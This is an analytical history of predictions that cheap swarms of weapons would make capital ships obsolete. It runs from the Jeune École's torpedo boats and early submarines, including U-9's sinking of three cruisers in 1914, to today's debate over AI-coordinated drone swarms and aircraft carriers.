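# Predictions that cheap swarms would make capital ships obsolete, from torpedo boats to AI-coordinated drones

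## What the prediction claims and what would have to be true

A capital ship is the most powerful and costly type of warship of its day, around which a navy builds its fleet. Battleships were the capital ships until the 1940s, and aircraft carriers have been since. Since the 1880s, naval officers and writers have predicted that large numbers of small, cheap weapons would make these ships obsolete. They predicted this first of torpedo boats, then of submarines, bombers and anti-ship missiles. Today they predict it of drones (uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles), especially those that use artificial intelligence (AI) to attack in coordinated groups.

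Cockburn (2026) argues almost without qualification in *The age of the aircraft carrier is over* that the spread of anti-ship missiles and drones has made carriers obsolete. Axios made a more conditional claim in *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024), reporting that American ships can usually shoot down drones that people steer one at a time, but that the same drones, which cost thousands of dollars each, could threaten multibillion-dollar warships if they attacked as a swarm. Axios quoted James Stavridis, a retired American admiral, and the novelist Elliot Ackerman, who thought that this moment had not yet arrived but was "rushing to meet us".

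The Strategist's *Why navies still matter in the age of drones* (2026) points out that mines, torpedoes, submarines, aircraft and missiles each prompted forecasts of the end of the surface fleet, and that navies adapted every time. This record is a reason to doubt the current forecast, but it does not settle the matter. Navies did eventually give up the battleship, and a forecast that has failed several times can still come true. Judging the current one requires examining its component claims separately.

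### What capital ships are for

A state has sea control when it can use a stretch of sea for its own ships and trade, and sea denial when it can only stop an enemy from using it. A state with mines, missiles and drones along its coast may be able to close a strait to tankers, but it cannot use those weapons to bring its own tankers safely across an ocean. The Strategist interprets the recent fighting in the Black Sea and the Persian Gulf as denial that never became control.

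Denial is easier than control, because it only requires making passage too dangerous, while control requires keeping passage safe enough, day after day, for ships that cannot defend themselves. Cheap weapons are therefore most useful for denial. Capital ships exist mainly for control and for attacking targets on land far from home. An aircraft carrier sails with its aircraft and escorting warships as a carrier strike group, which serves as an airfield that can move several hundred miles in a day and needs no host country's permission.

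Control of the sea has large economic consequences. *Collections* (2026), an essay on global trade and the United States Navy, puts imports plus exports at 190% of national output in Vietnam and 128% in Somalia, and argues that a breakdown of trade would hurt poor countries especially. Large warships are also used for diplomacy, and Defence iQ's *How Surface Warships Are Evolving for the Drone Age* holds that in peacetime no other diplomatic signal is as effective as a big warship arriving in disputed waters or an ally's harbour.

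Most defences of this kind, though, justify having a navy rather than having capital ships in particular. The Strategist argues that drones cannot provide secure trade routes, deterrence, diplomacy, policing or the endurance to sustain a campaign, but frigates can provide several of these. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still think that a fleet of smaller ships would be enough, so the case for the carrier has to rest on something that only a carrier can do, or that it does much better than smaller ships.

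### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People who call the carrier obsolete may mean any of three things:

- **Sinkable:** an enemy can sink or cripple the ship.
- **Uneconomic:** the ship costs more than it is worth.
- **Superseded:** something else now does the ship's job better.

Writers mix these senses of "obsolete". Cockburn's article treats vulnerability to missiles, cost overruns and breakdowns at sea as if they were all evidence for one verdict. *The Drone Revolution?* (2022) is more precise. It says some types of ship might become "essentially obsolete", meaning that they could not justify their cost against the new threat, which is the uneconomic sense.

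Infantry show that something can be "sinkable" without being "superseded". *The Changing Character of Warfare* (Hammes 2026), a set of lecture slides from the US National Defense University, prices a homemade attack drone at $500 to $1,000. It puts Russian killed and wounded in Ukraine at 35,000 for March 2026 and attributes 96% of them to drones. An infantryman is about as easy to kill cheaply as any target in war, but both armies still use infantry because someone has to occupy ground and nothing else yet does it as well.

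The comparison with soldiers does not show that carriers are still worth building, because an army can lose a thousand soldiers and still function, whereas the United States has only eleven carriers. Hammes estimates that a carrier with its aircraft costs more than $20 billion to buy and about $100 billion over its lifetime, and takes nine years to build. At those figures, a modest chance of loss can make a ship uneconomic even if nothing else does its job.

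### The argument in five premises

Whatever the weapon, the prediction has had the same structure. Its conclusion is that the capital ship will disappear, and it needs five premises:

1. A cheap weapon can disable the ship.
2. The attacker can find and reach the ship.
3. Enough weapons arrive together to beat the defence.
4. The defender cannot adapt at a bearable cost.
5. The ship's job can be dropped or done by something else.

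If premises 1 to 3 are true, a ship can be sunk. Adding premise 4 nearly shows that the ship is uneconomic. Only premise 5 shows that it has been superseded. Premise 5 could be true without the others, because a better way of doing the ship's job would retire it even if no enemy had ever threatened it. It is doubtful that the other four premises could retire a ship without premise 5. Forecasters have tended to give evidence for premises 1 and 3 and assume the rest.

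### Disabling, finding and reaching a ship

Premise 1 is easier to satisfy than it sounds because the attacker does not have to sink the ship. A mission kill, which leaves a ship afloat but unable to do its job, is enough. A carrier with a wrecked flight deck or a destroyer without its radar is out of the battle until it is repaired. Hammes says it takes an average of 1.2 cruise missiles to sink or disable a surface warship, a figure for ships smaller than carriers, and concludes that any ship can now kill any other.

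Cruise missiles are not the cheapest weapons, however, and more destructive weapons tend to cost more. In the same slides, an American one-way attack drone (an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target) costs $35,000 and carries an 18-kilogram warhead. A recent Ukrainian sea drone, an uncrewed boat, costs $700,000 and carries 650 kilograms. Both cost far less than a warship, but an estimate that assumes the cheapest drone's price and the heaviest drone's effect is wrong, because nobody sells a drone with both.

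Premise 2 concerns the kill chain, the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, aiming at and striking a target, then checking the result. Every step has to succeed, so the defender needs to disrupt only one, by hiding, jamming, deceiving or shooting. If each of the five steps up to and including the strike succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.33.

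Ships pose an added difficulty because they move. At 30 knots a carrier covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so an hour after a sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 9,700 square kilometres. BGR's *Drone Swarms Are Becoming The New Big Threat To Aircraft Carriers* treats carriers as easy to identify and track because they are so big. That is fair for a ship in a narrow strait but much less so for one in the open Pacific. Hammes expects ships to have fewer places to hide, with 100,000 small satellites in orbit by 2030, and argues that whatever emits a signature "will be seen". But he also notes in his slides that one Ukrainian strike drone, the FP-2, flies itself to fixed targets and needs a remote operator for moving ones.

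Small weapons have short ranges, small warheads, or both, and something has to carry them to an ocean battle. The main argument for large ships in the Hoover Institution's *The Carrier Air Wing And The Future Of Combat* is that, unless a country fights only along its borders, its cheap weapons need delivery, targeting, command and engineering support, and the whole system is no longer cheap. Ukraine's drones have low unit prices, but they depend on the Starlink satellite network, which a company worth $1.63 trillion took a decade to build. *Naval Drones* (Chong and Pratama, 2025) likewise finds that drones are only as effective as the satellite, intelligence and industrial networks behind them. This argument is sound, except that a network already built for other customers costs its next user far less than it cost to build.

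### Saturation and the two senses of "swarm"

A defence can engage only so many targets between detecting them and being hit. Saturation means sending more weapons than that at once. The weapons that get through are called leakers, and a handful may be enough for premise 3. The Strategist concedes that a destroyer might intercept most of an attack and still be damaged by the few that got through. Naval analysts model this with the salvo equation, which compares the number of shots that arrive with the number the defence can stop. Attackers can also exhaust a defence more slowly by using up its magazine depth, the number of defensive shots that a ship or fleet carries before it must reload.

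AI enters the argument mostly through the word "swarm", which can mean any large group attacking together or, more strictly, many vehicles that share information and divide tasks among themselves without a human steering each one. CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* uses the strict sense to correct press reports of Russian "swarms", which were many drones that each flew at a target without communicating with the others.

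*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) imagines a battle between two groups of 500 drones. One person controls the Blue group, which flies in scripted formation. Each Blue drone can avoid collisions and pick a nearby enemy, but several may pick the same one, and the link to the operator is a single point of failure. The Red drones repeatedly share what they know over short-range radio and agree to assign one drone to each target. If the enemy jams their link to headquarters or destroys some of them, the remaining drones reassign the targets. Bates and Quick insist that making each drone smarter would not produce this coordination. The hard part is keeping hundreds of machines in agreement about the state of the battle while some of them are failing, a problem that engineers of large data centres know well.

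In 2021, the US Air Force tested a very small swarm of four glide bombs that communicated after release to decide which would hit which target, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Beyond that test, the evidence conflicts. Bates and Quick reported in August 2025 that they had found no true swarm anywhere, though Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software they say is missing. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from 2026, describes current practice as one operator running many vehicles, with no swarming on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. In September 2026, Fink and Westlake wrote in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already used drone swarm systems. Some of this disagreement reflects real change over a year, and some probably comes from differing definitions, since only some writers count one operator with many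 drones as a swarm.

The distinction matters for premise 3 because loose swarms waste weapons. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, without good planning software, have been less efficient than smaller ones. A strict swarm would get more hits from the same number of drones. It would also help with premise 2, since it could keep tracking a ship after the defender had cut the swarm's link to its operators.

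### Adaptation and replacement

The usual evidence for premise 4 is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses. BGR compares a $35,000 Shahed, the Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, with interceptor missiles that cost $1.5 million to $4.3 million, so the defender spends 43 to 123 times as much as the attacker. According to McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, discussed the expectation that large-scale swarms would force adversaries to spend more on developing and producing low-cost counters.

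Comparing the missile's price with the drone's leaves out the value of the ship being defended. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $2 billion destroyer. The problem is firing one at every drone for weeks, when factories replace the missiles slowly. The ratio also changes when defenders use cheaper weapons. BGR reports a British naval laser at £10 a shot, and Hammes lists a $2,500 Ukrainian interceptor drone alongside a figure of 33,000 kills in March 2026. Hammes also notes that weather degrades a laser's beam, which needs time to burn through each target. 19FortyFive's *U.S. Navy Problem* objects that calling surface ships easy prey ignores how the defender will respond. That objection is right about method, but it doesn't establish what the response will cost.

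Besides imposing financial costs, drones can push warships farther from shore, as The Strategist accepts. A carrier that keeps its distance to stay safe sends its aircraft on longer trips, with less time over the target. An attacker could make premise 4 true in this way without ever hitting the ship.

Premise 5 gets the least attention, and the proposals differ most on it. A country that expects to fight only in its own waters can drop the carrier's job, since it has no need to carry air power across an ocean. For countries that do need to, the US Naval Institute's *Every Ship a Carrier* proposes spreading the carrier's work across the fleet by putting about ten mid-sized, AI-operated drones on ships of nearly any size. Hammes suggests converting merchant ships to carry missiles in containers, at about $125 million per ship, including weapons. But the Hoover Institution essay argues that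 smaller warships cannot reload at sea or switch missions within hours, and that a large carrier launches more flights a day than a small one can. Another Hoover Institution essay adds that a sustained bombing campaign still depends on carriers, airbases and crewed aircraft to deliver heavy loads regularly at long range.

In *The Surface Navy in an AI World*, Wirtz concedes more than the carrier's other defenders might like. Wirtz thinks cheap, increasingly autonomous weapons already matter more than the number of ships, and that a future frigate's distinctive contribution will be its crew, whose judgement on the spot is harder to replace than its missiles. If that is right, large navies will still need crewed ships at sea, but for a reason that no longer favours the biggest ones.

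## Torpedo boats and the Jeune École, 1870s to 1918

France was the first major naval power to act on the prediction. Admiral Théophile Aube became its navy minister in January 1886 and immediately stopped work on four battleships to concentrate on torpedo boats and fast cruisers. He led a group of officers, politicians and journalists called the Jeune École, or "Young School", because many of them were junior officers at odds with their admirals.

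### A weapon for the weaker navy

The British engineer Robert Whitehead built the first working self-propelled torpedo in the 1860s, while managing a factory at Fiume in Austria-Hungary. Compressed air drove it through the water, and it exploded against the hull below the armour. *French Torpedo Development before 1914* (Madsen, 2021) gives its advertised range as about 400 metres in good conditions. A 30-ton boat could now carry a weapon capable of sinking an ironclad, the armoured warship of the day. France bought the rights and began making torpedoes in 1873.

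The French navy needed a cheaper way to compete with Britain. Its fleet had achieved almost nothing in the war France lost to Prussia in 1870–71, and the army now came first. *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole* (Canuel 2018) reports that the government cut the naval budget from 210 million francs to 146 million. France had also tried for decades to get ahead of Britain by being first with steam, guns or armour, and each time Britain had responded by building more ships.

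In 1869, Captain Richild Grivel proposed that in a war with Britain, France should avoid the Royal Navy's 20,000 guns and attack the 50,000 merchant ships on which British prosperity depended. France would not need to sink most of them, because losses would push up insurance rates, and Grivel thought that after two or three years nobody would entrust goods to a British ship.

Aube extended this argument to all of France's enemies, strong or weak. He expected naval technology to stabilize until rival fleets differed only in numbers. The weaker side, knowing it would lose, would then keep its battleships in port, and fleet battles would stop. Cruisers would attack trade while flotillas of torpedo boats defended the coast and went on the offensive when they saw an opportunity. Gabriel Charmes, a journalist close to Aube, went further. In Madsen's account, he thought torpedo boats could operate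 independently and attack both warships and merchant ships. That would require the boats to operate on the open sea for long periods, whereas Aube mostly needed them for sea denial near their own ports.

### Price and politics

William Laird Clowes, a British naval writer who spent years watching torpedo trials, compared battleships with torpedo boats in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. Two British battleships, one of them second-class, had together cost nearly $5.9 million and carried over 1,000 men. Three torpedo boats cost less than $300,000 and carried 57. On average, each battleship cost about as much as thirty boats. A torpedo boat took three months to build and a battleship took three years.

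*What does the French 'Jeune Ecole' theory teach us* (Vallery-Radot, 2025) lists several other reasons the idea gained support, unrelated to its military merits. A press law of 1881 had made it easier for non-specialists to write about naval strategy, and many journalists took up Aube's cause. Small shipyards along the coast could build torpedo boats, which pleased local politicians, and a fleet of small boats gave junior officers more chances to command.

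The navy's senior officers also had a reputation as conservatives and monarchists, while republicans governed France for most of the 1880s. Canuel describes officers of the Jeune École secretly passing papers to radical members of parliament's budget committee. The left came to treat the battleship as a symbol of a timid leadership that repressed its sailors, and the torpedo boat as the more republican vessel. Senior admirals responded by moving closer to right-wing politicians. By the time anyone tested the boats at sea, both left and right had a stake in the result.

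### The French trials of 1886 and 1887

Aube's first well-known trial took place in fine weather off the Hyères islands, near Toulon, on 2 and 3 March 1886. The newspaper *Le Temps* reported on it, and its account survives in Papers Past's *Proving the Terrors of Torpedoes*. Cables held two torpedo boats in place while the ironclad *Amiral Duperré* steamed past at about 14 knots. The boats fired six torpedoes at different parts of the ship, and all six hit and exploded. One boat then ran towards the ironclad at nine knots, fired from 450 metres and hit. Two more boats fired while moving, and one torpedo hit lightly while the other missed by some metres.

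In all, eight of the nine torpedoes hit. The results refuted a British claim, based on an experiment at Bantry Bay, that a large ship's bow wave would push a torpedo aside. *Le Temps* concluded that a well-aimed torpedo fired from 400 to 500 metres "will certainly hit" under ordinary conditions, although one of the three fired from moving boats had just missed.

However, nobody was shooting at the boats, and their crews did not have to find the ironclad. The trial tested the aiming and striking stages of the kill chain but none of the earlier ones. An abstract of The Engineer's *French torpedo-boat experiments* says that Aube devised the series "in order to prove the importance" of torpedo boats.

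Aube deserves credit for going on to harder tests. Canuel records that he sent torpedo boats on a rough winter passage from the Atlantic ports to Toulon, set them against the battle fleet that summer, and let officers publish their impressions, good or bad. An essay of about 1903 for the U.S. Naval Institute, which collected the results of many navies' manoeuvres, reports that an early 27-hour cruise left the crews unfit for duty. Boats collided and engines broke down. Off Ajaccio in Corsica, only six of the twenty boats that formed up to attack a fleet were in condition to do so. Later, thirteen boats failed to catch a squadron that was steaming away at little more than half the trial speed of the slowest boat.

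*A Useless Fleet*, published in New Zealand's Te Aroha News in July 1887, gave a similar account. It reported that bad weather had seriously damaged nine of sixteen French boats on a short cruise, and that the best of them could not overtake a squadron ordered not to exceed ten miles an hour. The exercise may have taken place earlier than the article's date suggests, because Aube left office in May 1887 and, according to Canuel, his successor cancelled the large torpedo boat exercise Aube had planned for that summer.

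These results are bad for Charmes's claim, but some faults in the manoeuvres favoured the boats and others handicapped them. The planners arranged for the two sides to meet, so the boats never had to find an enemy beyond the few miles their crews could see, and the exercises tested few countermeasures. But many of the failures came from inexperience. The same crews who were exhausted after 27 hours could, after some months of practice, handle their boats for weeks in worse weather. France kept forty boats and 1,722 men in service for a year before the manoeuvres of 1888, and the boats did much better in them, though still not well.

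But training could not make a small hull steady in a rough sea. In 1885 the British took eight torpedo boats of 32 and 63 tons on a cruise with their ironclads. Clowes writes that three broke down on a calm sea, and that in half a gale the crews of some boats could neither eat nor sleep. He concluded that a torpedo vessel able to stay at sea had to displace at least 250 tons, four to eight times as much as those boats. A vessel that size could do more of what Charmes wanted, but it cost much more.

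### Two British exercises with opposite results

On the night of 8 August 1890, nine British torpedo boats left Guernsey in two groups to attack a fleet anchored at Plymouth, about 100 nautical miles away. Clowes was aboard one of the anchored ships. The rules forbade the fleet to sail until the next afternoon, and its admiral seems to have been unsure whether they also protected him from attack. He told his ships to keep a good lookout and have a few guns ready, but they had no nets out and no boats guarding the entrances. No one saw the first three attackers until they were inside the breakwater, and they had fired within about two minutes of the first gunshot. Clowes thought they had put two battleships out of action. The second group arrived two hours later, when the fleet should have been ready, and Clowes credited it with hitting a third. The umpires heard so many contradictory accounts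 that they refused to award hits to anyone.

The following summer Captain Samuel Long took a squadron against twenty boats based in Irish ports. He knew where the bases were, kept moving, and hunted the boats instead of waiting for them. The naval critic James Thursfield, whom the essay for the U.S. Naval Institute quotes at length, reported that no attack on an ironclad succeeded. The umpires ruled that four boats had been captured and that seventeen attacks had ended with the attacking boats temporarily disabled. Clowes counted eight torpedoes fired, of which three failed to run, three hit nothing, and one missed its target and drifted into another ship's net. The last hit its target, but the boat that fired it had been under fire for at least four minutes, and the umpires had ruled that boat out of action.

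Many officers thought the 1891 exercise showed that torpedo boats could be defeated, but it is weaker evidence than it seems about whether the boats were worth their cost. If a battleship costs as much as thirty boats, an attacker who loses one boat in every attack breaks even by sinking one battleship in thirty attempts. At that success rate, the chance of seventeen failures in a row would be (29/30)¹⁷, or about 56%, so seventeen attacks were too few to distinguish a useless weapon from one worth its price.

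The exercise was much better evidence about sea control. Long's squadron cruised the Irish Sea for a week, put two of the ships guarding the boats' bases out of action and lost no ironclads. Thursfield called Long "completely master of the situation", although a minefield had made him turn back from Belfast Lough. In the 1892 manoeuvres, the presence of 21 torpedo boats kept two British fleets from joining up for 48 hours, although the boats sank no ships. In 1893 the umpires ruled that torpedo boat attacks had sunk one battleship and four cruisers in five and a half days, for the loss of 27 boats and five cruisers. At Clowes's prices, 27 boats were worth nearly one battleship, so the exchange was roughly even. Thursfield concluded that the boat's "strategic menace is far more formidable than its real offensive capacity".

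By 1899 the British had also seen repeatedly in manoeuvres that a torpedo boat searching the open sea had very little chance of meeting a fleet, or even a single ship. A fleet could find torpedo boats more easily, because the boats had to keep returning to port.

### How the defence changed

The battleship's big guns were too slow to deal with small, fast boats, so navies added light quick-firing guns. How much these helped depended on how far away the boat was when the crew saw it. At 20 knots, a boat takes about 107 seconds to close from 1,500 metres to its firing range of 400 metres, but only about ten seconds from 500. Boats therefore attacked at night, when crews were likely to see them later.

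Searchlights were meant to give the gunners some of that time back. Clowes thought they had the opposite effect at Plymouth. He could follow the boats fairly well until the ships switched on their lights, which swung about until nobody could see anything, and gunners went on firing into their own smoke. Steel nets hung around the hull were simpler and could stop a torpedo, but they mainly protected ships at anchor. Long's squadron put its nets out in harbour and took them in before it sailed.

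The most important change was the torpedo boat destroyer, which Britain introduced in 1893. The first vessels that navies built to hunt torpedo boats, called "catchers", were unsatisfactory, but the destroyer worked. It was in effect a larger torpedo boat with better guns, fast enough to catch torpedo boats and big enough to go to sea with the fleet. It also carried torpedoes, so it could do the torpedo boat's job too. The British manoeuvres of 1901 included sixty destroyers and only twenty torpedo boats.

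The early destroyers displaced less than 300 tons. By the First World War new ones displaced around 1,000 tons, and the American destroyers that people now worry about losing to drones displace more than 9,000. The cheap boat that first carried the torpedo failed even though the weapon succeeded, because every improvement that made the boat more useful at sea also made it bigger.

Britain had to spend money to adapt. It ordered many torpedo boats in 1884, and in 1889 it committed to a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined. Weapons and Warfare describes another British "naval scare" in 1897 over swarms of French torpedo boats making coordinated attacks. But Britain could afford the spending, and France could not keep up. The prediction's fourth premise, that the defender cannot adapt at a bearable cost, was false here partly because the defender was richer.

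The torpedo also improved. The gyroscope kept it on a straight course, and Madsen gives the range of the French 1904 model as 2,000 metres at 24 knots, five times the range of Whitehead's early weapon. In American manoeuvres shortly before 1903, boats running at full speed hit with 12 of 14 torpedoes.

### The combat record

Supporters of the Jeune École emphasized the French victory over a Chinese fleet at Fuzhou in August 1884. Vallery-Radot credits two torpedo boats with sinking the Chinese flagship and calls their use decisive. But the boats carried spar torpedoes, explosive charges on the end of a pole, and the flagship was a wooden vessel at anchor. The battle showed that a brave crew could get close to an unready ship, but it did not test the Whitehead torpedo or an attack on an armoured fleet at sea.

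Whitehead torpedoes have a longer record. The figures for the Chilean and Brazilian civil wars come from the 1903 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. The Jutland figures are approximate and include torpedoes fired by all types of ship in both fleets.

| Action | Torpedoes fired | Hits | Circumstances and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldera, Chile, 1891 | 5 | 1 | Ironclad *Blanco Encalada* surprised at anchor; sank |
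| Brazil, April 1894 (second night) | 4 | 1 | Ironclad *Aquidabã*; sank |
| Port Arthur, February 1904 | 16 | 3 | Russian fleet surprised at anchor; two battleships and a cruiser damaged, none sunk |
| Jutland, 1916 | about 200 | fewer than 10 | Two alert fleets at sea; one old battleship sunk |
| Off Premuda, Adriatic, June 1918 | 4 | 2 | Battleship *Szent István* surprised at sea; sank |

The two ships that sank the *Blanco Encalada* were torpedo gunboats, a larger type than the torpedo boat. Clowes reports that only 80 of the ironclad's original crew of 300 trained men were aboard, and that when the lookouts saw the attackers, the bugler sounded the ordinary morning call instead of the call to action. A few hours later, in daylight, the same two gunboats fought an armed transport for about an hour and a half. They fired more than 400 shells, by the transport captain's estimate, but hit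 it only eight times and did little damage. Clowes could not think of a torpedo attack, in peace or war, that had succeeded without either darkness or complete surprise.

The Jeune École's supporters might have hoped for most from the attack on Port Arthur, where Japanese destroyers struck at night, before any declaration of war, against a fleet lying outside its harbour. The destroyers hit three ships, all of which the Russians eventually repaired. At Tsushima in May 1905, Japanese battleships and cruisers shattered the Russian fleet with gunfire during the day, and destroyers and torpedo boats attacked after dark. They sank the battleship *Navarin* and crippled another battleship and two old armoured cruisers, for the loss of three torpedo boats. That was a very good exchange, but the daytime gunfire had made it possible. Most navies took Tsushima as proof that the battleship was still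 the dominant warship.

At Jutland in 1916, a British destroyer's torpedo sank the old German battleship *Pommern* with her whole crew, but the most important torpedo attack of the battle hit nothing. When German torpedo boats fired about thirty torpedoes towards the British line, Admiral John Jellicoe turned his battleships away, and the British lost contact with a German fleet they had been close to crushing. Thursfield had seen a similar effect in 1892, when torpedo boats delayed two fleets for two days without sinking a ship.

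The clearest success came before dawn on 10 June 1918, when two small Italian motor boats happened on two Austro-Hungarian battleships and their escorts in the Adriatic. Luigi Rizzo's boat got inside the escort and fired two torpedoes at the *Szent István*, a modern battleship of about 20,000 tons. Both hit, and she sank within three hours. The other boat fired two at her sister ship and missed. Both boats escaped, and the Austro-Hungarian navy called off the raid for which the battleships had sailed. Two cheap boats, much closer to Ukraine's sea drones than to a destroyer, had sunk a capital ship and stopped an operation, but they did it in a narrow sea, in the dark, against ships that had not seen them coming. One such success in a four-year war does not suggest that a navy could have relied on repeating it.

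### Wrong, or right too early?

France got very little for its money. Twenty navy ministers held office between December 1887 and February 1906, and many of them changed the plan. Canuel describes the programme of 1890 as incoherent. It called for 24 battleships and 220 small torpedo boats, to please both sides, but left out the overseas coaling stations and torpedo boat tenders that Aube's strategy needed. In 1898 France and Britain came close to war over Fashoda, an outpost on the upper Nile. Torpedo boats could have raided the English coast, and attacks on trade might have hurt Britain eventually, but neither could have reinforced the small French party there. France backed down. In 1914 it had four modern battleships to Britain's 31.

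In the University of Queensland's *Naval History as Intellectual History*, the historian Knox Peden judges the Jeune École harshly, saying it caused "much wastage and confusion" in what France bought. Dahl (2005) is kinder in *Net-centric before Its Time*, arguing that the school's mistake was to be right too early. Dahl warned Americans who wanted to rebuild their armed forces around computer networks that they might be making the same mistake.

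There is a good case for Dahl's view. In 1882 Aube predicted that in a future war the weaker fleet would stay in port and fear of torpedoes would keep the stronger one there too. The only real activity at sea would be a merciless war on trade. Canuel notes that the historian Theodore Ropp thought this a fair description of 1914–18, despite Jutland and the Dardanelles. German submarines, the school's real successors, did the damage to trade that Aube had wanted his cruisers to do.

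The two verdicts are compatible, since one is about procurement and the other about the long-run direction of naval war. But "right too early" seems too generous in one respect, because a forecast without a date can always be called early, and a navy has to buy ships for a particular decade. A different vessel had made the torpedo a serious threat to trade by 1914, but that did not make the torpedo boats of the 1880s useful to France. Canuel stresses that the Jeune École's followers also refused to consider that the other side would develop defences, a mistake that had nothing to do with timing.

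Peden also warns about using the school as a precedent at all. People have described the Houthis, the Ukrainian navy, the Chinese navy and the United States Navy as following Jeune École strategies, which he takes as a sign that "some confusion is at work". Aube had a specific plan for a specific war, in which a poorer France would ruin British trade. By the time submarines could carry out something like it, Britain was France's ally, and the ships being sunk were helping to supply France.

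## Submarines, 1900 to 1945

Admiral Sir Percy Scott spent much of his career training the Royal Navy to shoot accurately. In June 1914 he wrote to The Times that submarines had made battleships useless, along with all his work on their guns. New Zealand's *Dominion* newspaper reprinted most of the letter as *Submarine Menace* (1914).

Scott concluded that, as the car had replaced the horse, "so has the submarine driven the battleship from the sea". He expected submarines to keep warships out of sight of a defended coast, so battleships could no longer bombard ports, blockade them or escort landing forces. They would also have no enemy fleet to fight, because no fleet would risk going to sea. British submarines could protect trade by closing the exits from the North Sea and the Mediterranean, and any German ships that got round Scotland would have nowhere to refuel. Scott expected enemy submarines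 to raid British harbours and coastal shipping, but he saw little danger to trade on the high seas.

He wanted Britain to stop building battleships and buy submarines and aircraft instead. But according to the New Zealand Herald's *Future of Submarines* (1914), he warned in July that Britain would need so many submarines that the cost of defence would rise enormously.

### The replies, and Fisher's flotillas

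Five admirals answered Scott in print. Scott reprinted pages of the criticism after the war in *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy* (1919). Lord Sydenham, a former secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, called Scott's theory a "fantastic dream". Lord Charles Beresford thought that submarines could operate only by day and that a machine gun could disable one. The *Daily Graphic* asked whether Scott was a dreamer like Admiral Aube, the leader of the Jeune École, or a man ahead of his time.

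Some objections were stronger than Scott allowed. The Dominion's *Battleship v. Submarine* (1914) reported the view of Admiral Reginald Bacon, who had run the navy's early submarine service, that a submarine was probably no better in rough water than a 125-foot torpedo boat. Admiral Reginald Custance pointed out that most torpedo hits in the Russo-Japanese War had been on ships at anchor or stopped. In the Taranaki Daily News's *Battleship v. Submarine* (1914), Sydenham advised treating the submarine as Britain had treated the torpedo boat and finding better ways to attack it.

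Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head from 1904 to 1910, had reached conclusions like Scott's a decade earlier. In January 1904 he predicted that within a few years no fleet could stay in the Mediterranean or the English Channel. Ross (2010) argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher planned to defend Britain against invasion with submarines and other small torpedo craft, freeing fast, heavily armed cruisers to protect trade around the world. Historians call the home part of this plan "flotilla defence".

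Historians dispute whether the navy ever adopted flotilla defence. *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* points out that Fisher stationed a new fleet of modern battleships on the North Sea and relied on it in his plans for war with Germany. Nicholas Lambert, who developed the flotilla defence theory, dismisses the early plans as a smokescreen. He may be right, but his reading sets aside the main documents that contradict the theory. The historian Christopher Bell, whose research the International Churchill Society (2014) summarizes, finds that Winston Churchill, the navy's minister from 1911, would not rely on flotilla defence in the North Sea either. Even in a memorandum on how submarines would close the Mediterranean to large warships, Fisher (1913) wanted a supreme fleet in the North Sea. He clearly hoped that submarines would take over much of the battleship's work, but there is little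 evidence that Britain relied on them for its defence.

Fisher saw the danger to trade more clearly than Scott did. Early in 1914 he wrote a memorandum which, according to Hansard (1918), went to the prime minister and Churchill but not to the Committee of Imperial Defence. A submarine had no spare men to put aboard a captured merchant ship and could not escort it into port, so the submarine could only sink it. Fisher called this barbarous but thought Germany might do it anyway. Churchill replied that he did not believe a civilized power ever would.

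### What an early submarine could do

A submarine of 1914 was a small surface vessel that could dive for a few hours. The German U-9 displaced about 500 tons and could make 14 knots on the surface but only about 8 underwater, where it ran on batteries that drained quickly at that speed. From a periscope a metre above the waves, the horizon is less than four kilometres away.

Most warships could outrun a submerged submarine, so it had to start ahead of its target and wait. If the submarine's speed is *v* and the ship's is *V*, the submarine can reach the ship's path in time only from within an angle θ on either side of the ship's course, where sin θ = *v*/*V*. Against a ship moving at 10 knots, a submarine making 8 knots can attack from within 53° on either side. At 18 knots the angle shrinks to 26°. The torpedo's range widens these angles somewhat, but a ship that speeds up from 10 to 18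 knots still roughly halves the arc from which a submarine can reach it. Zigzagging also helps, because a submarine in the right place for one course may be in the wrong place for the next.

### U-9 and the three cruisers

On 2 September 1914 the *Dominion* concluded that the war had not confirmed Scott's prediction, since British battleships were still in the North Sea. Twenty days later the German submarine U-9 sank three British armoured cruisers, the *Aboukir*, *Hogue* and *Cressy*, off the Dutch coast.

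The Admiralty's *Naval Staff Monographs (Historical)* (1924) show how much luck and carelessness contributed. The Germans had sent U-9 to attack troopships that they wrongly believed were sailing to Ostend. Gales had driven the cruisers' destroyers back to Harwich. The squadron had seen no submarines in five or six weeks on patrol, and it was steaming towards U-9 on a steady course at 9 or 10 knots. Churchill had written four days earlier that such ships "ought not to continue on this beat", but internal politics at the Admiralty kept the order from taking effect, according to The National Archives' *The 'live bait squadron'*.

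At about 6.25 a.m. Lieutenant-Commander Otto Weddigen hit the *Aboukir* with one torpedo from 500 yards. Her captain thought she had struck a mine and called the other ships closer. The *Hogue* stopped to lower boats, and Weddigen hit her twice from 350 yards. The *Cressy* stayed to pick up survivors, and he fired his last three torpedoes at her. Two hit, and she sank. More than 1,450 men died. Weddigen's submarine, with a crew of fewer than thirty, had destroyed three 12,000-ton ships in about an hour and a half.

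This was strong evidence that a submarine could sink a large warship, but weak evidence that it could drive a fleet from the sea. The cruisers were slow and unescorted, and two of them were lost because they stayed to help the first.

That night the Admiralty ordered large ships not to go to the aid of a torpedoed ship. It also stopped sending armoured ships to patrol those waters. Ships came to routinely steam faster and zigzag where submarines might be present, and battleships sailed behind a screen of destroyers. *Lessons of the Naval War* (The Naval and Military Record, 1918) observed that no battleship now put to sea without torpedo craft to escort it. Weddigen died in March 1915, when the battleship *Dreadnought* rammed his next submarine.

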